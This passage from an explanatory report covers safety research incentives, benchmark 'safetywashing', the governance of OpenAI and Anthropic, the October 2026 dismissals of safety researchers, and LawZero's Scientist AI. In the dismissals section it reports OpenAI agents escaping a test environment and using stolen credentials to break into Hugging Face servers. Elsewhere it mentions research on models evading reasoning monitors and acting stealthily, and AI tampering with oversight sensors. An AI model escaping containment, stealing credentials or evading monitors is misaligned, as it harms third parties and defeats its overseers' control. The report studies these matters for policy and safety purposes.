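They then asked how each approach would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators, and the usefulness of its products. Human feedback does well on all three. Safety by design does badly, because it may take years and may at first produce less capable systems. Research on model organisms could hurt a company, since a model built to deceive might alarm the public and encourage new regulation. A company whose own research had demonstrated a danger might also find it harder to argue in court that it had not known about it.

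Delaney and colleagues therefore expected research on model organisms, safety by design, and the safety of several AI systems together to progress slowly without outside money. If they are right, a funder interested in superintelligence should be wary of assuming that companies will eventually do this work.

The table is less clear evidence of commercial motives than it looks. Delaney and colleagues discuss the techniques of debate and weak-to-strong generalisation under the heading of human feedback, but researchers designed both for systems that people cannot supervise unaided. Some of the 31 papers may therefore belong to the direct approach. Delaney and colleagues also think Anthropic may have written most of the papers on models' internal workings because of its particular history and values, and their analysis of incentives deliberately excludes company values.

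An organisation with a zero in the table may still have done the work. DeepMind had a team studying game theory and interactions between AI systems, but a search for safety terms in titles would miss one of the team's papers, "Melting Pot 2.0". An earlier version of the study also missed relevant papers because of an error in the researchers' code.

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do more research on control, meaning precautions that should work even if a model is misaligned. Google DeepMind appears to have done so. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 14 of its outputs, including a study of whether models can evade monitors that read their reasoning, and tests of models' ability to act stealthily. Another output reports negative results for a popular method of studying models' internal workings, and the team then gave that method a lower priority. So companies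 sometimes publish disappointing findings, although reporting that a research method failed is less embarrassing than reporting that a product is harmful.

### Safety and ethics researchers seldom write together

Strauss and colleagues count research on bias as safety research, but Delaney and colleagues mostly leave it out. Their percentages therefore differ partly because of their definitions, which reflect a wider disagreement among researchers about whether work on bias is part of safety.

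Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then checked the results with a language model. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 used only ethics terms, and 609 used both. They found that about 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics.

Roytburg and Miller also found that 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher were connected through shared co-authors within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the researchers' labels at random. The two groups are therefore further apart than chance would explain, but not enormously so.

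Roytburg and Miller place more emphasis on their finding that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the communities. They conclude that contact depends on a few people and could easily break down. But with shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of this concentration would exist whatever subjects the authors studied.

Individual researchers also cover both subjects more often than their collaborations suggest. Among authors with at least two papers in the sample, 51 per cent had used terms from both lists. A single stray term was enough to count an author, so the share with a serious interest in both is probably lower. Roytburg and Miller did not compare employers, so their study does not show whether companies or universities do more to keep the communities apart.

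### Safety tests that mostly measure ability

A count of safety papers is only as good as the label "safety". Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether common safety benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare models, measure anything beyond general ability. If they do not, a company can train a larger model, watch its safety score rise and announce progress on safety. The researchers, several of whom worked at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tested this as follows:

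1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They put the tests on a common scale and found the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. Statisticians call this the first principal component. It accounted for about 71 per cent of all the variation, and Ren and colleagues used it as each model's capability score.
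3. They gave the same models a safety test, arranged so that a higher score always meant a safer model.
4. They ranked the models by capability and by safety, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed.

The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation. If no models tie, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if they are exactly reversed. Suppose five models have the same order on both tests, except that the third and fourth change places. Then Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Anyone who knew how capable these models were could predict their safety scores quite well.

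Ren and colleagues found that tests of general ability had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, and they called correlations below 0.4 low. A safety test that correlates as strongly with ability tests is hard to tell apart from another ability test.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 0.89 |
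| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral rules | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to defeat its safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids seeking power or doing harm in text games | −0.50 |
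| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks mostly followed models' general ability. For ethics, the results depended heavily on the test. More capable models were better at recognising what is right, but they were also more likely to flatter users and behaved somewhat worse in the text games.

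Even two measures of the same property can give very different impressions. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, because it also improves when a model is right more often. A measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.20. A company could report the Brier score and appear to have made its models much better calibrated when they had mainly become more accurate.

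A test with a high correlation can still be useful, because researchers can keep the model fixed, apply a safety method and see whether the score improves. Ren and colleagues accept this, but say that later researchers tend to stop keeping the model fixed once a benchmark becomes popular.

Their criticism of scalable oversight also depends on how the benchmarks are used. GPQA and QuALITY measure a model's ability when it answers the questions alone. But researchers can also use them to test whether a weaker judge can get correct answers out of a stronger model, and that result depends on the method of supervision as well as the model's ability. It would be a mistake to report the stronger model's own score as progress on oversight.

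Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons for safetywashing. People assume that anything a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want good publicity, and researchers describe their work as safety to win grants. The second would affect companies and the third nonprofits, but the study did not measure how often either happens.

*Safetywashing* criticises both research strategies. It dismisses much abstract argument about alignment for failing to predict which test scores would rise with ability. It also advises researchers to look for faults that will persist or get worse in larger models, rather than spend time on those that will probably disappear anyway. That advice is close to the direct approach, except that Ren and colleagues want measured trends to guide the choice. Those trends came from models available in 2024 and may not hold for a superintelligence.

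### Wentworth's streetlight

In December 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most safety researchers work on problems they can solve instead of those that might decide whether people survive. He compared the field to a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

He explained this partly by selection. Suppose Alice spends a few months on how to make a model reveal what it knows when people cannot check its answers. She understands the problem well enough to see that she is making no progress, and moves to policy. Bob works on debate and produces some small results. Funders keep supporting Bob because they can see his results, although they cannot tell whether his work makes a superintelligence any safer.

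This process could change a field quickly even if nobody preferred easy problems at the start. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 newcomers split evenly between easy and hard problems. Each year 80 per cent of those on easy problems continue, but only 40 per cent of those on hard ones do. After three years, about 26 people would remain on the easy problems and 3 on the hard ones.

Wentworth thought companies choose among theories in a similar way. He imagined a chief executive called Sam who wants to win the race to advanced AI and needs a safety strategy. Sam consults Eliezer, who thinks alignment is incompatible with racing, and Paul, whose views can barely be read as allowing it. Sam adopts a version of Paul's views and continues racing. The names almost certainly refer to real people, but Wentworth offered no evidence that any company had chosen its strategy this way.

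Wentworth also thought that people shy away from hard problems. For example, a newcomer might notice that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check it, see no way to start, and switch to something easier. She may tell herself that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. He proposed recruiting people who have roughly the skills of a physicist with a doctorate, and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

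The paper counts support part of Wentworth's description. Delaney and colleagues' sample had 31 papers on human feedback and two on safety by design. But papers are a kind of visible result, which Wentworth says the field rewards. The counts will therefore exaggerate the share of people working on easy problems, because they leave out anyone who spends years thinking about a hard problem without publishing.

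In spring 2024, about 125 alignment researchers answered an AE Studio survey, reported in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations and the study of models' internal workings, followed by other research on existing methods. They were less enthusiastic about having AI systems solve alignment, and least enthusiastic about theory. Yet they generally did not think that current research was on track to solve alignment, or that it covered the plausible approaches well.

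The survey supports Wentworth better than the paper counts do, because many of the same people favoured the more measurable work and doubted that the field was doing enough. AE Studio suspected respondents liked such work because it brings quick and prestigious results. But the survey did not establish why, and AE Studio was itself interested in promoting neglected approaches. Researchers might also think the field is behind because it has too few people or too little time, and still believe it has chosen the right problems.

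The sample has other weaknesses. AE Studio recruited almost everyone through two online forums and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40 per cent had been in the field for two years or more. They worked at companies, universities and nonprofits, but AE Studio did not compare these groups in its main results.

People in the field also disagree about what else might help. Respondents in *Big Picture AI Safety* (FAR.AI, 2024) mentioned technical solutions and a fundamental science of AI, but also regulation and spreading a safety mindset among AI researchers. In a February 2026 poll of people attending a summit on existential risk, only 15 per cent of 58 respondents put technical safety research among the three fields that most needed significantly more resources, while larger shares chose advocacy and policy. The organisers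 had invited people who already worried about such risks. Because the question was about extra resources, respondents may have thought that technical research was important but already well supported.

Some researchers have become more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a safety job because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. He thinks current strategies will be enough to keep AI under human control. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. If they are right, the supposedly easy problems were the important ones. Transformer argues that some of the biggest problems remain far from solved.

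### The case for working on problems that can be solved

One reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correctly prioritising problems that researchers can make progress on. Wentworth granted that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. The reviewer added that most work in any field is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway.

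Working on solvable problems also builds skills. A newcomer who runs a small experiment soon finds out whether it worked and learns to design a better one. Newcomers to theory often lack such feedback, and even experienced theorists can spend years on mathematics without knowing whether it will help. Open Philanthropy had this difficulty when it tried to judge MIRI's results in 2016.

This work can also produce useful methods, as Christiano's backflip experiment showed. Neural networks are another example. Researchers improved them on one measurable task after another until they overtook the methods of critics, who had said that the networks learned only the surface patterns of language and missed its meaning.

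That comparison only partly supports the case for incremental research. People improving language models could always check whether the new model answered better, but Hubinger fears they will lose this ability as systems improve.

Neither the paper counts nor AE Studio's survey followed individual researchers for long enough to show whether people who begin with easy problems later move to harder ones. If they often do, the easy problems are good training, but if most keep working on easy problems, Wentworth's selection model looks more accurate.

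### Employers, funders and unpublished work

Companies decide what to publish, which can distort comparisons between subjects. Suppose a company has 60 projects on human feedback and 40 on resisting attacks. It publishes half of the first group but only a quarter of the second, because details of its defences would help attackers. Outsiders would see 30 papers on feedback and 10 on attacks and conclude that feedback received 75 per cent of the effort instead of 60. Delaney and colleagues expected research on resisting attacks to be especially likely to stay private. They added that some safety research also makes models more capable, which gives companies a reason to keep it from rivals.

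Strauss and colleagues found fewer public generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that DeepMind may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. But the numbers also fell noticeably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which had no competing products to protect, so company secrecy is unlikely to be the only cause.

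Company and university research also overlap more than the counts show, because Strauss and colleagues gave each author a single employer. A professor who spends two days a week at Google therefore counts entirely as a university researcher or entirely as a company researcher. Christiano, who worked at both Berkeley and OpenAI in 2016, would have been hard to classify.

An author's employer may not be the one paying for the research. If a company funds a doctoral student or gives a laboratory free use of its models, the resulting paper can still count entirely as university work. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little co-authorship between the companies they studied and universities, but co-authorship counts would miss this kind of support.

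The hardest problem is telling whether an organisation influences what its staff research or hires people who already share its interests. Strauss and colleagues note that experts constantly move between universities and companies, so a researcher could compare what the same people published before and after they changed jobs. Even then, people may change jobs because their interests have already changed.

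A better test would use a change that employees did not choose, such as OpenAI's closure of its Superalignment team in 2024. A study could compare the members' papers from before and after the closure with those of similar researchers at Anthropic or Google DeepMind over the same period. If the former team members turned to the problems of current products much more than the others did, that would be evidence that the employer had changed their priorities. The study would have to include those who left OpenAI, because the people most committed to superintelligence research may have been the first to go.

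## Company structure and the independence of company researchers, 2015 to 2026

A safety researcher at an AI company answers to managers, who answer to a board of directors. Whoever chooses the directors can therefore influence which research the company pays for and whether it acts on the results. OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted unusual rules meant to stop investors from making the final decisions about safety.

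### OpenAI turns to investors

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit, so that it could develop AI for the benefit of humanity without having to earn anyone a return. Its backers announced pledges of $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations. By 2017 its leaders thought they would need billions of dollars a year for computing power, which a nonprofit could not raise by selling shares. The founders discussed setting up a for-profit company but could not agree on who would control it. Musk left the board in 2018.

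In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn. Gadinis (2026), in lecture slides on AI companies, gives the cap as 100 times the investment. An investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything more would go to the nonprofit. The cap would matter only if OpenAI succeeded enormously, so investors still had plenty of reason to want growth. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and far more later.

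The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Gioino (2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*) that nobody had ever judged this arrangement the best one possible. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit and then had to accommodate investors.

### The board removes Altman and loses

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors, including Sutskever, removed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board and gave little further explanation. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. All but one of the original directors eventually left.

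Altman had earlier quarrelled with Helen Toner, an OpenAI director who also worked at a Georgetown University research centre, over a paper she had co-written. The paper compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of Claude. Altman complained to her that it could harm OpenAI, and *The New York Times* reported that the company's leaders then discussed removing her from the board.

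It is still unclear how much the directors' decision had to do with safety. Fried and Reiter (2026) write in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the directors apparently acted at least partly because they thought OpenAI's mission required it. But WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated for the new board, blamed a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings. The two explanations overlap somewhat, since directors cannot oversee safety if they don't trust what the chief executive tells them.

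The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a 2025 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that he returned because Microsoft was both an investor and a supplier, and because OpenAI could not replace its workforce. Many employees also owned shares and expected to sell some of them soon at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, so they would have lost a lot of money if the company had collapsed. They may also have been loyal to Altman or unimpressed by the board's explanation.

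Critics of such boards usually fear that directors with a social mission will give in to investors, but Fried and Reiter worry that they may also go too far in pursuing the mission. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies in which people who answer to nobody but themselves can override investors for the sake of a mission sharply at odds with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Unilever accepted an independent board at Ben & Jerry's when it bought the company in 2000. In 2021 that board announced that it would not renew the Israeli licensee's licence, because it objected to sales in the occupied territories. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value as a result, and in 2022 it gave the licensee everything he needed to go on selling there permanently, which was the opposite of what the board wanted.

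Fried and Reiter think the same happened at OpenAI, where Altman stayed while safety-minded directors and researchers left. Their warning is fair, but two cases are little evidence. Altman would also have stayed if the board had done nothing, and safety researchers had been leaving since 2020. The events are at least as consistent with the directors having had too little power. Any board will find it hard to impose a costly safety decision if the staff can leave together and another company will hire them.

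### What the OpenAI Foundation kept

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which its nonprofit would give up control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states. In October 2025 it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on their profits. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company.

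The Foundation appoints every director, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions. In agreements with the attorneys general, OpenAI accepted that the committee could halt a model's release and that directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when dealing with safety and security. This duty is stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation.

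Much the same people hold both sets of powers, which weakens the arrangement. Gioino reports that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, and Fried told her that Altman had selected the current board. Fried doesn't expect these directors to do anything drastic soon, but he thinks people should judge such rules over decades, since the directors' successors may be less agreeable. If the agreement got in the way of selling shares to the public, he also wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to loosen it. OpenAI has removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, but Fried thinks this matters less because the attorneys general still require a focus on safety.

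Public benefit status does little by itself to protect safety research. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to weigh the public purpose, so members of the public cannot enforce that duty. A company can also give up the status. Gadinis notes that Musk's AI company, xAI, kept it for only about a year.

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that its leaders had taken his donations for a charity and then turned the charity into a business. At the trial, former board members testified that Altman had misled them. On 18 May 2026, a federal jury found against Musk because he had sued after the filing deadline. The jury could reach that conclusion without deciding whether OpenAI had done anything wrong, so the verdict did not settle whether the company had abandoned its mission.

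### Anthropic separates votes from money

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Dario Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it is unproductive to argue with somebody else's vision, and that people who disagree should pursue their own. Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from the start, so it never had to convert from a nonprofit to a for-profit company.

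In 2023 Anthropic added a Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that they would at first fill one of five board seats, later two, and then three. The trustees elect their own successors. Paul Christiano was among the first five, but he left in 2024 to work for the US government's AI Safety Institute.

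AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected in 2024 that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch" and think it makes the arrangement workable, because trustees who know that investors can dismiss them are less likely to wreck the company. They acknowledge that it also makes trustees less able to pursue their mission. A trust that can act only when a large majority of investors will tolerate it is of little help when safety would cost those investors a great deal.

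The forum writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found another weakness. By October 2026 the trust had the right to fill four of the seven board seats, but one of the four had been empty since May. Its appointees therefore held three of the six occupied seats. Until the trust filled the vacancy, Amodei and the other two directors could have outvoted them, because Amodei, as chief executive, had the deciding vote in a tie.

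On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Under the structure described in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust still elects most of the directors. A company owned by the seven founders gets a single Class F share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The public can buy Class A shares, which carry the other 49.9 per cent. Business partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold shares with no vote, and employees get shares with a vote only on certain matters.

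The founders' share carries no right to profits, so their control no longer depends on their wealth. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Since the 846.8 million shares that Anthropic put into a fund for public benefit are about 5 per cent of the company, each founder owns about 1.4 per cent and all seven own about 10 per cent. At the $1.5 trillion valuation forecast in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), 1.4 per cent would be worth about $21 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and can do so without losing any of the 50.1 per cent.

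That could make a founder more willing to delay a profitable model. It also gives a few people a great deal of power. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to the other shareholders. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the company that holds it. So if only three remained, two of them could decide how to cast 50.1 per cent of the vote.

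The question of who could now override the trust matters more for safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees can override it together. If that is right, outside investors have lost much of their power over the trust, but employees whose savings are in Anthropic shares have gained some. At OpenAI in 2023, employees in a similar position helped defeat the board.

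Accounts also differ on whether the trust could stop a dangerous release. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article in German, describes a trust that can block important decisions under undisclosed terms. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. Both may be correct if the trust acts through the directors it elects, though replacing directors would be a slow way to stop an imminent release. According to loops, Anthropic must warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model.

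The trustees might also need help to recognise the danger. Of the four in office that October, one ran a global health charity, one ran a national security think tank, one had chaired the Federal Reserve, and one studied physics at Harvard. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

| Decision | OpenAI since October 2025 | Anthropic under its October 2026 filing |
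|---|---|---|
| Appointing directors | The Foundation appoints all of them. | The trust elects a majority, and the founders' share normally decides the rest. |
| Blocking a release | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can do it. | Management or the board can do it. The trust can press or replace the directors it elected. |
| Changing the safety rules | OpenAI would need the attorneys general to modify their agreement. | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust, on Mowshowitz's reading. |

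OpenAI's Foundation has more formal power over releases, while Anthropic's trust is more separate from the people it supervises. Neither structure gives individual researchers a right to publish their results or keep their jobs.

### Contracts that kept former employees quiet

In May 2024, days after Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that the company had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Those who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred signatories from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance, left without signing and expected to lose equity that he estimated at about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

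Altman apologised and said that he had not known about the threat to employees' equity and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Piper then reported that his signature was on company documents that made the threat possible. OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and told Kokotajlo that he could keep his equity. In July McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic had put similar promises in some severance agreements, though without tying them to equity. He said the company had stopped doing so and would not enforce the old promises against anyone who raised safety concerns.

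These contracts make it harder to interpret the earlier silence of former staff. The staff may have had few complaints, or they may have kept quiet because OpenAI could have punished them for complaining.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a "right to warn". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and that many of the risks they worried about were not illegal. In 2025, California passed a law that protects some AI company employees who report catastrophic risks to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it does not cover reports to a nonprofit evaluator.

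### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company's first explanation was that they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), a blog post that draws on larger news outlets, reports that they were accused of sharing confidential material with an outside safety organisation.

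In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August.

The three researchers denied misconduct in a public letter on 8 October. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' claims. Korbak had heard that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but talking to METR was his job and nobody gave him more details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the letter, he had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term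 corporate interests.

OpenAI answered the next day that an investigation had found clear policy violations. It called these a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not describe what the researchers had shared.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule because he thinks an outside investigator needs the information, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know what the three disclosed, whether their managers had approved similar disclosures before, and how OpenAI treated other employees who made them. OpenAI has good reason to protect some information, since a leak could reveal security weaknesses or help a competitor, but it could have described the kind of information involved without repeating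 it.

The effect on other employees is the same whichever account is right. The three wrote that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they used to. This is an allegation from people with a grievance, and nobody has published a survey of the remaining staff. But a safety researcher who doesn't know which conversation with METR led to Korbak's dismissal has reason to tell METR less.

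According to Bot Mutiny, the researchers addressed their letter to several bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. The committee can veto OpenAI's safety decisions, and it may need information from researchers like these to know when to do so.

The case somewhat supports the hypothesis that researchers criticise an organisation less when its managers can dismiss them. Like these three, Leike made his strongest public criticisms only after he had left. *Fortune*'s sources on the Superalignment team stayed anonymous to protect their jobs or shares. This evidence is lopsided, though, because complaints resolved internally rarely make the news.

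### Papers that companies delayed or blocked

The best-known dispute over publication concerned AI ethics. In 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. Google said the paper ignored relevant research. Gebru objected to how Google had made that decision and soon lost her job. Google said she had resigned, and she said she had been fired. Reuters then reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics and had asked some authors to "strike a positive tone".

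Commercial secrecy later became a more common reason for withholding research. In April 2025 current and former Google DeepMind researchers told the *Financial Times* that the company could hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. One also said that the company had blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT, and that managers feared it would look like an attack on a rival. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security vulnerabilities.

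OpenAI's economists have had similar complaints. *Wired* reported in December 2025 that the company had become more reluctant to publish findings about AI's possible harm to the economy, and that one of them, Tom Cunningham, had left partly for that reason. OpenAI disputed this and said it had widened its economic research. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, left in 2024. He thought some company limits on publication were reasonable, but felt that OpenAI's had become too restrictive.

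These cases suggest that companies are most cautious about findings that customers, regulators or rivals could use against them. An abstract result about future systems may pass review more easily than a measurement showing that the company's newest model is unsafe. None of these is a confirmed case of a company suppressing research on how to align a superintelligence.

Companies do sometimes disclose bad news. OpenAI itself revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and then invited METR to investigate. But the victim was another organisation with a large technical staff, so the incident would have been hard to keep secret for long. A company can much more easily hide a worrying test result from a model it hasn't released.

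### What researchers gain and give up by joining a company

Supporters of working at a commercial laboratory can cite research such as OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, which outsiders could hardly have done in full, and Anthropic's argument that safety researchers need the largest models. An employee may also persuade colleagues to adopt a remedy before a model's release, which published criticism cannot guarantee.

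Access to a model lets a researcher study it but doesn't give them the freedom to choose the question. The Superalignment team worked inside OpenAI and still could not get the computing power it wanted. A nonprofit researcher without access to the model cannot run the experiment at all, while a company researcher may run it and then need a manager's permission to publish. Outsiders will easily see the lack of access, because the nonprofit researcher can complain about it.

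The pressure to earn money is also growing. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, so it is in no immediate danger. But it has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, which is about twelve years of revenue at the rate of $16.8 billion it earned in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue was growing by 45 per cent a quarter, so covering the commitment could take far less time if customers keep buying and Anthropic keeps releasing models they want. The trust and the founders' share protect the company from shareholders who demand quick profits, but Anthropic still has to pay its suppliers.

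Mowshowitz also reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, which Anthropic thinks it must achieve to avoid losing to its rivals. He takes this to mean the company will not slow down much on its own. Fried and Reiter similarly conclude that if one company gives up a profitable opportunity for its mission, companies without such guardians will rush to take it. Therefore, even if a safety researcher at Anthropic convinced the trust, the founders and the whole board that the next model was too dangerous to build, another company could still build it.

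Researchers who want to learn how training changes the goals of the most capable models have a strong case for joining a company to get access to them. The case is much weaker for those who want to establish whether that company's safety claims are true, because the employer can refuse publication and end the work. Giving outside evaluators the same access as employees is one way to keep the benefit without letting the company fire them.

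## Nonprofit, university and government alternatives, 2025 to 2026

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, advised safety-minded employees of the leading AI companies to leave. In his open letter, Bengio (2026) admitted to past motivated reasoning of his own. He had told himself that any catastrophic risks were remote and that others would deal with them, which let him carry on with work he loved. Researchers who take his advice will still need another source of money, models and computing power.

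### LawZero and Scientist AI

Bengio's organisation, LawZero, is a Montreal nonprofit that grew out of the Quebec AI institute Mila. It incorporated in May 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). LawZero is developing Scientist AI, which it wants to explain and predict without pursuing goals. The Logic reports that the system will also have no memory. Dung and Mai thought Scientist AI might avoid the danger that good behaviour in training generalises badly.

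Bengio worries that both stages of an ordinary chatbot's training can produce goals. Imitating people's writing may copy human motives such as self-preservation, and training on rewards favours whatever behaviour earns them. Scientist AI would learn only to judge how likely statements are to be true. An abstract on Yoshua Bengio's website describes a "Predictor" that approximates the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities a perfectly consistent reasoner would hold after seeing all the data. Such a reasoner does not pick one theory and trust it. It averages over every theory that fits:

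P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data).

Suppose the Predictor has to estimate the chance that an AI agent's action would do serious harm, and two theories fit the data. The first is 90 per cent likely to be right and puts the chance of harm at 0.1 per cent. The second is 10 per cent likely and puts it at 30 per cent. The average, weighted by how likely each theory is, is about 3.1 per cent. A system that used only the more likely theory would report 0.1 per cent and might let the action through.

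The training data would consist of "epistemically contextualized" statements, which roughly means that each comes with information about how it is known. If a website claims that a drug is safe, the Predictor should learn that someone made the claim, then work out separately whether it is true. This is meant to keep the Predictor from repeating whatever people write most often.

LawZero's safety argument is that such a system could honestly predict what agents will do without being an agent. An agent chooses its output for the effect it will have, whereas the Predictor would be trained only to match the data and would not be rewarded for changing the world. The argument is plausible for an ideal predictor, but a real neural network would only approximate one, and its errors might be largest in the unusual cases that matter most. LawZero would also have to prevent the Predictor from influencing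 its own training data. If people acted on a prediction and developers then trained the Predictor on what happened, the prediction could score well because it had caused the outcome.

Even a perfect predictor could become part of an agent. A short program could repeatedly query it for the action most likely to achieve some goal, carry out that action and report the result back. The combined system would then pursue a goal even though the Predictor itself had none. Karnofsky's "tool AI" (2012) had the same weakness. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", which is why LawZero has recruited a prominent board. The board can decide who gets LawZero's own system, but it could not stop other developers from copying the method once LawZero published it.

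Agents might also outcompete Scientist AI. Bengio calls the pressure on companies to automate work "irresistible", and a system that only answers questions automates less. In response, LawZero proposes using Scientist AI as a guardrail for companies' agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action is harmful and block the action if that probability exceeded a set threshold (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes this as a check on models that organisations are already running.

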